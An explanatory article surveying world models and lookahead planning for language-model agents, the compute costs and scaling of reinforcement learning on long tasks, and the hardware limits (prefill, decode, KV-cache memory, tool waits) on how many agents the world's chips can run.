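A text world model takes a description of the current situation and a proposed action, and predicts in text what would happen next. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys such models for web pages, terminals, software tools and the replies of human users.

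The model can write out the entire new situation or only what has changed. A web page can be thousands of tokens long, but a click usually changes only a small part of it. At 100 tokens a second, a 5,000-token page takes 50 seconds to write, while a 50-token description of the change takes half a second. Li and colleagues cite a study in which short descriptions worked about as well as full pages for comparing actions over a short horizon. As the horizon grew, though, the short descriptions became less accurate faster than the other forms of prediction. Small omissions may matter more when later predictions build on them.

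Language models can predict the next state very accurately in simple environments. Li and colleagues cite an experiment in which models were right about 99% of the time in text-based household and science tasks. Even at 99% accuracy per step, a long simulation will probably contain a mistake.

A language model can't predict some facts. It may correctly predict that a financial service will return a company's name, a date and a share price, but it can't predict today's price. Its simulation can help an agent decide which service to call, but the agent still has to call the service to get the price.

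Another approach is to have a language model write a program that simulates the environment. Running the program usually takes far less computation than generating each result as text, and its rules stay the same from one step to the next. This works best where the rules are precise, as in a board game or a booking system. But if the model has misunderstood a rule, the program will repeat the mistake every time that rule applies.

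### How prediction errors grow

To look several steps ahead, a learned model has to use its own predictions as input, so an error in one step carries into the next. *World Models*, a broad survey (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026), lists this compounding of errors among the field's persistent problems.

In a simple version, each step adds a new error of size ε and multiplies the existing error by L. After H steps, the error is

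ε × (1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1)).

Suppose a model misjudges a ball's position by one millimeter at each step, and each step also multiplies the existing error by a factor L. If the ball is settling at the bottom of a bowl, earlier errors shrink. With L = 0.8, the total error never exceeds five millimeters. If the ball is rolling across a flat table, L may be about 1, and the error reaches ten millimeters after ten steps. If the ball is bouncing between obstacles, a slight difference in angle leads to a large difference later. With L = 1.2, the error is 26 millimeters after ten steps and 187 after twenty. The useful length of a simulation therefore depends on the task as well as the model.

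Predictions can also get worse because earlier predictions give the model unfamiliar inputs. Song and colleagues trained LaLa-World to predict only the next state from real observations. To predict six steps ahead, it has to use its own slightly wrong predictions as inputs, and these may not resemble anything in its training data. Training on longer simulated sequences could help but takes more computation.

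Song and Cai (2026), in *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models*, compared how quickly errors build up in two kinds of planner. The tasks consisted of interdependent jobs, and the planner had to predict how each action would change the status of every job. A wrong prediction or an invalid action counted as an error. Language-model agents made an error at 24.0% of first steps and 39.3% of tenth steps. A planner that used a small neural network trained on these environments made an error at 13.7% of first steps and 16.7% of tenth steps.

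The small model made fewer errors, but its planner completed only 56.5% of tasks, compared with 66.8% for the language-model agent, which was better at working out what the goal required. A hybrid of the two completed 83.8%. The small model predicted the results of the available actions, and the language model chose an action and reconsidered when its own prediction differed from the small model's.

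Most of these figures come from a program that imitates GPT-4o-mini, an older and fairly weak model. When Song and Cai ran GPT-4o-mini itself, the hybrid cut the share of wrong status predictions from 17.6% to 3.5% and used about 20% more tokens. But the agent completed every task with or without the hybrid. It saw the real result after each action, so a wrong prediction didn't have to ruin the rest of the plan.

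### How planners exploit a model's mistakes

A planner looks for the sequence of actions with the best predicted result, but the model may have overestimated that result. The more sequences the planner tries, the more likely it is to find one that the model badly overestimates. For example, if a model wrongly predicts that a cup will move whenever the gripper passes close to it, the planner may choose a quick pass that never touches the cup.

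More search can do harm. Suppose one plan is truly better than the others, which are equally good. The model's scores contain random errors, and the best plan's advantage is twice the standard deviation of those errors. The planner picks the best plan about two thirds of the time when it has ten to choose from, but only about one time in six when it has 500, because one of the other 499 will usually have a large error in its favor.

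The example is deliberately harsh, since trying more plans normally finds better ones too. The extra search helps when the real differences between plans are larger than the errors in their scores. Simulating further ahead usually makes those errors larger, so beyond some point a longer horizon can lead to worse decisions. This may have happened in MuZero's longest Atari searches.

Average prediction accuracy is an unreliable guide to how well a model will work in a planner. Song and colleagues built versions of LaLa-World on several language models. One, based on Nemotron, predicted held-out data almost as accurately as the standard version, but its accuracy barely changed when they reversed the direction words, for example from "left" to "right". It had apparently learned how scenes tend to change but little about how the action affects them, and planning requires a model to predict exactly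 what difference the action makes.

Planners can limit the effect of model errors in several ways. They can simulate only a few steps ahead and use a value function to estimate the rest, or replan often from observed results. They can also train several models and avoid plans for which the models' predictions differ, since a plan that scores well because of one model's error may score poorly under another. Using several models multiplies the compute for each simulated step by the number of models.

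### When a short look ahead is enough

Hong and colleagues tested whether an embodied agent, one that acts through a physical or simulated body, benefits from planning several actions at once. In a simulator, a robot arm had to fit objects into a cupboard with compartments of different sizes. The agent proposed several possible actions, had a language model score each one, and carried out the highest-scoring one. It then assessed the outcome and used that assessment to retrain itself during the task.

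One version chose a single action at a time. Another planned at least five actions, carried out the first and planned again, which took about five times as much computation per step. The two were about equally successful. The single-action version fitted 60.2% of the objects into the cupboard and put 25.3% in their designated compartments, compared with 57.8% and 25.8% for the version with longer plans.

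Hong and colleagues explain that the agent often can't tell whether an object will fit until it tries. If the first placement fails, the other four actions in the plan are useless. Considering more candidates for the next action raised the share of objects fitted from 53.0% with one candidate to 60.0% with six, but the share fell to 58.8% with ten.

On household tasks spread over several rooms, a Monte Carlo tree search that looked up to three steps ahead succeeded 15.4% of the time, compared with 33.7% for the paper's full method, and used five to eight times as much computation. This comparison understates what search contributed, because the tree search didn't include retraining. Without retraining, the paper's method succeeded only 12.5% of the time, so tree search did slightly better but took 10 to 16 times as much computation. Retraining on real results improved success much more than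 tree search did, with much less computation.

An agent may still need to look ahead when its actions use up something it can't recover. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that pay for each tool call from a fixed budget. An agent that spends most of its money on the first call may be unable to finish. The researchers ruled out tree search because an agent can word a tool call in countless ways and running it along every branch would take too long. Their method, INTENT, simulates a single trajectory instead.

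Before each tool call, INTENT has the agent continue its plan while a language model simulates the tools' replies. The simulation assumes that every call achieves its purpose, which reveals the sequence of calls the agent plans to make. INTENT separately estimates each call's chance of success and divides the call's price by that chance to allow for retries.

For example, a $10 call with a 50% chance of success and a $15 call with a 75% chance each have an expected cost of $20. A plan with both calls has an expected cost of $40, which fits a $50 budget. If the expected total is too high, INTENT blocks the next call and shows the agent why, so it can look for a cheaper plan. An adjustable factor makes the rule stricter or looser. If the agent's next action matches the plan INTENT has already approved, INTENT does not need to run a new simulation.

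On 765 tasks with invented prices, GPT-4.1 mini solved 30.9% within budget when given only the prices, and 63.8% with INTENT. For GPT-5 nano, success rose from 48.5% to 76.0%. INTENT used about three times as many tokens with both models. Part of the improvement came from blocking overspending, since a simpler method that also did this reached 44.9% and 57.2%. A variant of INTENT that simulated one trajectory with random successes and failures, instead of assuming success and adjusting the cost, reached 58.9% and 71.4%. Liu and colleagues didn't test a tree search over simulated replies, so their results don't show that one trajectory is better than many.

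Tree search may be practical when the choices are fewer and the predictions shorter. *Lookahead-R*, by Wu, Guo and Li (2026), helps an agent choose a tool from a short list. A model with 8 billion parameters predicts whether each tool will work, how useful its result will be and roughly how long it will take. A tree search then uses these predictions to rank the tools. On the hardest of its tests, the ranking scored 91.40% on a standard measure of quality, compared with 90.16% for the best earlier method.

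## Can training replace planning at run time?

A chess program can search for a good move before each turn, or its developers can run a huge number of searches in advance and train a network on the results to choose moves without searching. Computer scientists call this second approach amortization because it spreads the computation used in the original searches over every move the network later plays.

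*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* describes a network that plays strong chess without searching. The network learned from Stockfish, a chess engine that does search. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds evaluating each of 15.3 billion combinations of position and move, which would take a single machine 8,864 days. In a tournament between programs, the network was rated 2,299, and Stockfish, with the same 50 milliseconds per legal move, was rated 2,711.

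Networks that learned from search still play much better when they also search at run time. AlphaZero's policy network rated 1,777 alone and 2,470 with 400 simulations per move. For Leela Chess Zero, the figures were 2,292 and 2,858. Replacing search with a trained policy also saves computation only if the policy takes little computation to run. The network trained on Stockfish's scores has to evaluate every legal move separately, and its developers call it impractically slow for computer tournaments.

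### Expert iteration

A policy that imitates a fixed search program will rarely become much better than that program. Expert iteration avoids this limit by using the policy to improve the search. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, call the policy the apprentice and the search the expert. The apprentice plays against itself to produce a set of positions, and the expert searches for a strong move in each. The apprentice then trains to imitate those moves. In the next round, the apprentice guides the expert's search, which finds better moves for the apprentice to imitate.

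Training and run-time planning have complementary strengths. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) notes that a search finds strong actions in one position but does not generalize to others, whereas a network can. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero combine the two in a cycle in which the network guides the search and is then trained on the results.

Anthony and colleagues tested the parts of the cycle in Hex. A network trained on 400,000 positions won 87 of 162 games against the search it had learned from, which ran 10,000 simulations per move. When guided by the network, the same search won 97% of games against the unguided version. Running the network halved the search's speed, but an unguided search with twice as many simulations won only 56% of games against the original.

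Most of the running time went into searching for moves to imitate. That work is easy to divide among machines because each position can be searched independently.

### Learning from results that a program can check

Language models usually learn long tasks through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes the actions that earned rewards more likely. The most common tasks have results that a program can check, such as math problems with known answers or code with tests. Repeated attempts replace the tree search, and the program identifies which attempts training should reinforce.

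In a widely used method called GRPO, the model attempts each task several times, and each attempt gets a score of

(its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation.

If four of 16 attempts succeed, each success scores about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all 16 fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from those attempts. A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts will fail all 16 on about 85% of tasks.

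Reinforcement learning can train a model to solve on the first attempt problems that used to take it many tries. But it may also make further sampling less useful. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-14B on 48,000 math problems and found that the average number of distinct strategies it used per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. In mathematics, success on the first attempt typically rose while the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts fell. But on BoxNet, a planning puzzle that the original model rarely solved, first-attempt success rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and success within 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%.

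### Why long tasks are expensive to train on

Suppose a chip runs one attempt at a time, and the only feedback from each attempt is whether it succeeded or failed. The table compares attempts that take one minute of machine time with attempts that take ten hours.

| | One minute | Ten hours |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts per chip-hour | 60 | 0.1 |
| Verdicts from 1,000 chips in a day | 1,440,000 | 2,400 |
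| Tasks covered, at 16 attempts each | 90,000 | 150 |
| Time for 1,000 updates, one after another | 17 hours | 14 months |

If the agent succeeds at only 1% of the ten-hour tasks, about 22 of the 150 will produce any success to learn from. Running several attempts at once on each chip increases the number of verdicts in both columns, but long attempts need larger KV caches, so fewer fit on a chip. Adding chips doesn't shorten the times in the last row if each update must wait for attempts by the newly updated model.

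A pass-or-fail verdict also carries little information. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an article for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord estimates that each token provides about 3 bits of information for most of pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of existing text. In reinforcement learning, a verdict provides at most one bit, and it provides that much only if the agent had an even chance of success. At a 1% success rate, the average is about 0.08 bits. Ord guesses that an attempt at the hardest tasks o3 could manage took more than a million output tokens, so each token of training would yield less than a millionth of a bit.

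Ord cautions that these are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that some bits are more useful than others. Knowing whether a repair worked helps more than knowing the exact wording of a hasty online comment. Partial scores can also provide more information. A program that could check a ten-hour attempt every ten minutes would return six results per chip-hour instead of 0.1.

Intermediate checks also help show which actions mattered. GRPO gives every action in an attempt the same score, so if one mistake among 3,000 actions ruins the attempt, training discourages the other 2,999 as well. It therefore takes many attempts to distinguish good actions from bad ones. Chen and colleagues found that researchers usually respond by creating signals for individual steps. They warn that if training and testing use signals based on the same mistaken idea of progress, the tests may not reveal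 the error.

A value function can supply such signals, but it also takes computation. Training the agent for command-line tasks in *T1* (2026) required two networks of 122 billion parameters, one to act and one to estimate how well the task was going.

### Idle chips and out-of-date attempts

In the simplest form of training, the model makes a batch of attempts and updates only after all of them finish. A few attempts usually take far longer than the rest. *ReFlow* (2026) reports that GPUs could sit idle for up to 60% of each training cycle, even with a small model on eight GPUs. Adding chips doesn't speed up the slowest attempt, because the speed of moving data through memory limits how fast a model generates text, according to *DORA* (2026). The slow attempts are also some of the most useful for training, so developers can't simply discard them.

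Many developers therefore train asynchronously, with one set of chips making attempts while another updates the model. *GLM-5* describes such a system, which could run more than 1,000 attempts at once. However, if the model updates every half hour, a ten-hour attempt spans about 20 versions, and its early actions come from outdated ones. Learning from those actions can make training less efficient or unstable.

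*Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates the aging of an attempt while it runs from its aging while it waits for the trainer. Better scheduling can shorten the wait, but a long attempt will still age as it runs. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) drops attempts that are too many versions old, which wastes the computation that went into them. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) instead considers what fraction of an attempt's tokens are recent. It also describes a bias at the start of training, when short attempts finish first and the model could learn a false connection between length and success. Generating several batches before the first update gave long attempts time to finish.

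*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve asynchronous training jobs that processed more than 80 million attempts. Capacity reached 8,576 GPUs for running the model and 1,920 for updating it. At those peaks, more than four fifths of the GPUs were allocated to producing experience.

Training also takes time on the ordinary computers that run the agents' commands. *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates that, for a million attempts of 150 steps each, the slowest system it tested would take 5,316 more machine-hours than the fastest.

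### How much does more reinforcement learning help?

Ord argued in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025) that increasing test-time compute improves performance far more than increasing reinforcement learning compute by the same multiple. The main evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. On AIME, a mathematics contest, 100 times as much test-time compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, matching the full gain from 100 times the test-time compute would take 10,000 times the reinforcement learning compute.

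Matching the gain from using x times as many tokens at run time takes about x² times as much reinforcement learning. Comparisons of later models roughly fit this rule. With perhaps ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, o3 matched o1's scores using about a third as many tokens.

Early gains from reinforcement learning added little to total training compute because it started as a tiny share. Increasing it tenfold from 1% of pre-training compute would raise the total by only about 9%. Once it equals pre-training compute, a tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord expected leading developers to reach that point soon, and concluded that further progress would depend mostly on longer reasoning, which requires more compute each time a model is used.

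But, as in Jones's Hex experiments, which option takes less compute overall depends on how much the model will be used. Let R be the compute already spent on reinforcement learning and D the compute for running the model over its lifetime. Using x times as many tokens adds (x − 1)D, and matching that with training adds (x² − 1)R. By Ord's own rule, training therefore costs less when

D > (x + 1)R.

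Using training to match a threefold increase in tokens makes sense if D is more than four times R, but for a hundredfold increase it makes sense only if D is more than 101 times R.

Epoch AI agreed that, for tasks a model can already solve with more thinking, longer thinking often takes less compute than more training. But it doubted the 10,000-fold figure because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes and the charts had few data points. Better methods may also have improved the return on training since o1 and o3. Training can also let a model do tasks that it couldn't do before with any amount of thinking.

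Part of Epoch AI's case rests on a study by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, who spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours comparing training methods, mostly on mathematics. They fitted each method's results with the curve

gain = (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B),

where R₀ is the success rate before training, A the ceiling, C the compute spent, C_mid the compute that yields half the possible gain, and B the steepness. *EdgeBench* fitted agents' progress over 12 hours with a curve of the same form. If B is 2, close to what their recipe, ScaleRL, achieved in one comparison, then ten times C_mid yields 99% of the possible gain.

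In the largest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted results up to 100,000. The ceiling on the success rate varied by method. Calculating the network's final layer more precisely raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 in one test, and letting the model write longer answers slowed early progress but raised the final success rate. A larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. An asynchronous method that updates the model in the middle of its attempts reached about the same ceiling as the more common asynchronous method, with less compute. It worked best when the trainer could run up to eight updates ahead.

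These results support Ord's view that returns diminish, but also show that the rate depends on the method, the model and the length of its answers. The 10,000-fold figure describes OpenAI's early results on one contest and shouldn't be used as a general constant. Khatri and colleagues left multi-turn agents to future work, so their curves don't show what happens on long tasks.

Later evidence is mixed. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that success on training tasks rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of training steps, and that accuracy also improved on tasks the model hadn't seen. When training penalized long reasoning, the model first learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, then began to reason longer again and improved further. Cheng and colleagues found that the training data and the kind of task affect how well such curves predict later training, and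 *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that no scaling law holds for every environment. According to *Elastic Horizon* (2026), an earlier study by Hilton and colleagues found that a longer task changes the coefficient of the scaling relationship but not its exponent. If that holds for language-model agents, a longer task multiplies the compute needed for training, but each further tenfold increase in compute has the same effect as before.

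Training can also increase the work an agent does at run time. The agent in *T1* took an average of 94.4 turns per task after reinforcement learning, compared with 41.1 for the original model. Its success rate rose from 56% to 78% on medium tasks and from 20% to 33% on hard ones.

### Practicing in faster or simulated environments

Developers can get more training from each hour by making practice tasks run faster. In *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained agents that build machine-learning models. Running such an agent's code once takes nearly 200 seconds on average, so eight attempts of 20 steps each at one training task would need about nine hours of execution. The researchers used language models to create similar tasks with 50 to 200 data samples each, which cut the average to under 15 seconds. Agents that practiced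 on these tasks won medals in real competitions 20% to 67% more often, in relative terms, than agents trained only to imitate examples.

An agent can also practice inside a learned world model. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, an agent that learned to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft without playing the real game during training. Experienced players need about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, to do this. Dreamer 4 learned a world model from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, then improved its policy inside that model with reinforcement learning.

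In 1,000 hour-long games, Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe 29% of the time and found a diamond 0.7% of the time. An agent built on Google's Gemma 3 and trained only to imitate people made the pickaxe 11% of the time. An earlier version of Dreamer, in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), learned to find diamonds without human recordings but needed 100 million steps in the game, or about 58 days of play at 20 steps a second.

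Dreamer 4's simulator generates 21 frames a second on one Nvidia H100 chip, only slightly faster than Minecraft, which runs at 20. Its main advantage is that an untrained policy can make mistakes without breaking a robot or waiting for someone to reset the scene. Dreamer 4 learns the diamond hunt as a series of intermediate tasks, in an order the researchers supply. The world model retains only 9.6 seconds of history, and a value function estimates rewards beyond the end of each simulated rollout.

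### When a trained policy isn't enough

A policy may fail in situations that differ from its training. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) tested a 270-million-parameter chess network trained without positions that can arise only after a pawn turns into another piece. On ordinary positions, the network chose Stockfish's top move 56.3% of the time. That fell to 30.5% on positions with extra pieces and to 2% on boards with up to 15 knights, although 90% of its moves there were legal. The network also played worse than search-based engines in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting positions. A search can use the rules to work out what follows from an unfamiliar position.

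A changing environment has a similar effect. If a company redesigns its website every month, an agent that has learned the old menus must explore again or get more training. That training can damage other skills. When Cheng and colleagues trained two models on the same math problems, many of the models' scores on other subjects moved in opposite directions.

Some problems also require search because nobody has found the answer yet. A policy can suggest promising experiments or proof steps, but a person or machine still has to try them. A network that does a fixed amount of computation per answer almost certainly cannot solve every case of a problem as hard as general planning.

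### How often a task must recur

Suppose that training costs T, a task costs s with search, and the trained policy does it equally well for p. Training saves money if the number of times the task will recur before the policy goes out of date is more than

T / (s − p).

If training a policy costs $90,000, running it costs $1 per task, and search costs $10 per task, training breaks even after 10,000 tasks. If the policy fails on a fifth of tasks and the agent notices and searches instead, the average cost rises to $3 per task and the break-even point to about 12,900 tasks. In the chess example, labeling the training data took as much search as Stockfish would use to choose about 510 million moves at 1.5 seconds each, not counting the compute for training or running the network.

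For long tasks, T depends on s, because each training attempt takes about as much compute as doing the task. If training takes 100,000 attempts and halves the compute needed for each later task, it breaks even after 200,000 tasks, however long they are. A large company might sort that many customer messages in a week, but few organizations will ever have 200,000 similar ten-hour projects. A developer that trains one model for many customers can count all their projects toward that total, especially if practice on one kind of project helps with others. A customer with an unusual project will usually do better to pay for a longer attempt than for training.

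## Which hardware limits bind, and is there enough hardware?

Training can make an attempt shorter or more likely to succeed, but the attempt still has to run on chips. The speed of the chips' arithmetic limits how fast a language model reads its input. When the model writes, the arithmetic units sit idle much of the time until data arrives from memory.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) describes a simple model of both phases and uses it to estimate how many tokens the world's chips could produce. The example is Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model with a trillion parameters, running on Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 linked chips. The rack can compute and move data at the same time, so Epoch AI takes the length of each phase to be

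time = max(time to compute, time to move data).

### Reading and writing

Engineers call the reading phase prefill. All the input is available from the start, so the model can process its tokens in parallel. Kimi K2.6 is a mixture of experts, a network in which each token passes through only some of the parameters, here about 32 billion. Each token requires one multiplication and one addition for each of those parameters, so a request of 8,000 tokens requires about 5 × 10^14 operations. The rack can do 7.2 × 10^17 operations a second and would finish these in 0.7 milliseconds. Attention, which compares the tokens with one another, brings the total to about 1 millisecond.

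Reading B requests therefore takes about B milliseconds of arithmetic. Loading the parameters, about 500 gigabytes, takes 0.9 milliseconds at the rack's full bandwidth of 576 terabytes a second, and the rack can load them once and use them for every token of every request. With 100 requests, the arithmetic takes about 100 milliseconds, while loading the parameters still takes about one.

In the writing phase, known as decode, each token depends on the one before. At every step the rack has to load the parameters again, plus the KV cache of every request, and each load yields only one new token per request. Writing 1,000 tokens for each of B requests takes about

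868 + 0.5B milliseconds

of data movement, which is longer than the arithmetic takes.

The 868 milliseconds go on loading parameters, and they hardly depend on how many requests there are. This is why providers serve many users in one batch. With 100 requests, each one's share of the loading is about 9 milliseconds, and with 1,000 it is less than one. (In very small batches the rack can skip experts that no token needs, which saves some of the loading.)

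Providers can also overlap the two phases. While the rack waits for memory during writing, its idle arithmetic units can start reading the next batch. A batch then takes about

max(1.5B, 869 + 0.5B) milliseconds.

Memory bandwidth is the limit for batches of up to about 869 requests, and each extra request adds only half a millisecond to the batch's processing time. In larger batches, the arithmetic units are always busy, and total output stops rising at about 670,000 tokens a second. Longer inputs make arithmetic the limit at smaller batch sizes, because the arithmetic for attention grows with the square of input length. With 25,000 input tokens per request, this happens at about 130 requests.

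Real systems fall well short of these figures. Epoch AI fitted the model to 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same design, and found that the chips achieved about 65% of their stated arithmetic speed and 30% of their stated bandwidth. Each step also had a fixed delay of about 5 milliseconds, partly because the chips have to communicate. With these corrections and some refinements, the estimate for one rack falls from about 640,000 tokens a second to 400,000. The lower figure is still an extrapolation, since the test runs were much smaller than a full rack.

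### Why speed costs more

A provider can make each agent faster by running fewer on each rack, but the rack then produces fewer tokens in total. The table gives rough figures, with Epoch AI's corrections applied to the formulas above, for agents that read 8,000 tokens for every 1,000 they write.

| Agents sharing the rack | Tokens per second for each | Total tokens per second | Relative cost per token |
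|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 36 | 356,000 | 1 |
| 5,000 | 61 | 303,000 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 105 | 105,000 | 3.4 |
| 100 | 124 | 12,400 | 29 |

Cutting the number of agents from 10,000 to 5,000 makes each agent about 70% faster and raises the cost per token by less than a fifth. Cutting it from 1,000 to 100 makes each agent only 18% faster and raises the cost per token more than eightfold, because the fixed delay and loading the parameters now take up nearly all the time. In practice, a provider with so few users would put the model on fewer chips and waste less.

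There is little reason to pay for a chatbot that writes faster than people can read. Epoch AI pointed out in an earlier newsletter that agents have made reading speed an obsolete standard, since nobody reads most of what they write. In spring 2026, ordinary services wrote several times faster than people read, but that is still slow for an agent that has to write millions of tokens. Epoch AI's spot checks found roughly 30 to 35 tokens a second for GPT-5.5, 40 to 45 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 50 to 60 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

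An agent that has to write 10 million tokens in sequence needs 3.3 days at 35 tokens a second, or 2.8 hours at 1,000 tokens a second.

### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding can produce several tokens for each load of the parameters. A small draft model predicts the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all in a single pass, much as it processes input. If the draft model proposes four tokens and the main model accepts only the first two, the pass yields those two plus the main model's own third token, so one load of the parameters produces three tokens instead of one. Some models have the drafting part built in.

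Epoch AI estimates that the best versions of speculative decoding triple the speed of writing for a given batch. Total output rises by a factor of only 1.6 to 2, because the draft model doesn't speed up reading. The method uses otherwise idle arithmetic capacity, so it adds nothing to total output once a batch is large enough to keep the arithmetic units busy.

At 5 milliseconds per step, a single agent can generate at most 200 tokens a second without speculative decoding, or about 600 with it, even if it has the rack to itself. Reaching 1,000 tokens a second requires shorter steps, through better software or different hardware.

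Cerebras makes one such alternative, a chip the size of an entire silicon wafer. It keeps data in memory on the chip, which is much faster than the separate memory that Nvidia's chips use but holds far less. On December 1, 2026, Cerebras and Nvidia announced that they would combine their systems for agents, using Nvidia's chips to process the input and Cerebras's to generate the output. According to Voltgrid News' *Cerebras-NVIDIA Collaboration* (2026), the companies gave no benchmarks and named no customers, so it is too early to say how fast the combined system will be or what it will cost.

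### Memory for long records

Epoch AI's main example, with 8,000 tokens of input, is a poor match for coding agents. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) introduces a hardware test that replays 393 sessions of staff at the research firm SemiAnalysis using Anthropic's Claude Code. The median request had 142,000 tokens of input and 444 of output.

Although the input was 320 times as long as the output, the chips had little new text to process because the system could reuse more than 95% of the input from the KV cache. *Agentic AI Workload Characterization* (Yuan, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) traced agents on five benchmarks and found the same thing. With good caching, most of the model's work is generating output, provided that the cache survives from one turn to the next.

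By Epoch AI's figures, Kimi K2.6 needs about 35 kilobytes of cache per token, or 5 gigabytes for a record of 142,000 tokens. A GB200 rack has room for about 2,600 such caches once the parameters are loaded. It could not generate tokens for all of them at once at a reasonable speed, because every step would require reading all 2,600 caches. The calibrated bandwidth is enough for only about 700 at 35 tokens a second each, without speculative decoding. The remaining space can hold the caches of agents that are waiting for a tool, as many are at any given moment.

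When memory runs out, the system has to drop some of the cache and process the same text again later, which leaves less arithmetic capacity for new work. Quilici and colleagues showed how large this effect is by running DeepSeek V4 Pro on two kinds of Nvidia chip. The B300 has 50% more memory than the B200 but had room for almost twice as many cached tokens, 43 million against 22 million, presumably because the parameters take up the same space on both. The B300 system found 91% of its input in fast memory with 384 sessions at once, while the B200 system found only 73% there with 196.

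The B200 system recovered nearly another 20% from the server's ordinary memory, which is slower but more plentiful. This kind of overflow can save considerable time with long records. In one system that Quilici and colleagues describe, fetching a 32,000-token record from ordinary memory took about 0.32 seconds, while reprocessing it took about 2.5 seconds.

Software can waste memory the hardware provides. An early version of AMD's serving program found earlier text in its cache but then discarded over 90% of the matches because a small piece of accompanying data was missing. After AMD's engineers fixed this, the share of input reused rose from 5.6% to over 96% on the same chips. Reading input and writing output can also slow each other down. When the developers of another program, SGLang, made it alternate between the two, total output rose by 141%, but the median wait for the first token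 of a reply rose from 36.5 to 59 seconds.

### Waiting for tools

Agents also spend time waiting for compilers, tests and searches, most of which run on ordinary processors. Faster AI chips do nothing for that part of the work. By Amdahl's law, if tools take 40% of a run and the model becomes ten times as fast, the whole run becomes

1 / (0.4 + 0.6/10) ≈ 2.2

times as fast. Even an infinitely fast model would make it only 2.5 times as fast.

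The AgentX sessions allow a more realistic estimate. The median gap between one reply and the next request was 3.84 seconds, mostly spent on tool use. A reply of median length takes 12.7 seconds to write at 35 tokens a second and 0.44 seconds at 1,000.

| Writing speed | Writing | Tools | Share of the time spent on tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 tokens a second | 12.7 s | 3.84 s | 23% |
| 150 tokens a second | 3.0 s | 3.84 s | 56% |
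| 1,000 tokens a second | 0.44 s | 3.84 s | 90% |

Between the first row and the last, writing becomes almost 29 times as fast, but the whole step becomes only 3.9 times as fast. The step time excludes the model's reading time. It is also only a rough guide, because it combines two medians, and a few long replies and waits account for much of the total time. About a tenth of the gaps lasted more than a minute, probably in many cases because the agent was waiting for a person.

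Tools matter more for other kinds of agent. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* measures several, including research and coding agents, and reports that parts outside the language model, such as code environments and document searches, often account for most of the time and cost. The machine-learning agents that Zhou and colleagues trained are an extreme case, because their code took nearly 200 seconds to run. If such an agent writes 1,000 tokens per step at 35 tokens a second, making the writing instant would shorten the step by only an eighth.

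Faster models also need more processors, because an agent that gets through its steps 3.9 times as fast calls its tools 3.9 times as often. *CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency* (2026) cites earlier findings that conventionally equipped servers handle agents' fragmented workloads poorly. One remedy is to give idle processors to other jobs, which makes better use of the machines but doesn't make the agent's own commands finish any sooner.

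An agent's use of tools also changes during a run. Yuan and colleagues found that agents mostly read and explore at first, then run commands and write files. A provider that reserves the same processors for an agent for the whole run will probably leave some of them idle early on.

A slow tool can also tie up AI chips, because the agent's cache occupies memory while the agent waits. A provider can keep the cache only for a limited time. Anthropic's default is five minutes, according to Quilici and colleagues. An agent whose tests take ten minutes may need its whole record processed again before it can react to the results.

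Developers can avoid some of the waiting by dividing a test suite among many machines or having the agent run only the tests that a change could affect. It is harder to shorten a single long compilation or an experiment that must run to completion.

### How many agents could run at once?

Epoch AI applied its calibrated model to all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, about 3.4 million chips with roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. The last column divides each result by 35 tokens a second, the slowest speed Epoch AI considers acceptable.

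| Tokens read for every 1,000 written | Output tokens per second | Agents writing at once |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 570 million |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 170 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 14 million |

Making the input 16 times as long cuts output by a factor of 40. So the world's chips could run hundreds of millions of agents or about 14 million, depending mainly on how much input each one has to process.

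The lowest figure is probably too pessimistic for agents. Epoch AI treated every request as a single turn, in which the model processes all 128,000 tokens from scratch before writing 1,000. A coding agent on its hundredth turn already has nearly all of that text in its cache, which saves most of the arithmetic. The total also excludes agents that are waiting for tools, so more sessions could be running than there are agents writing.

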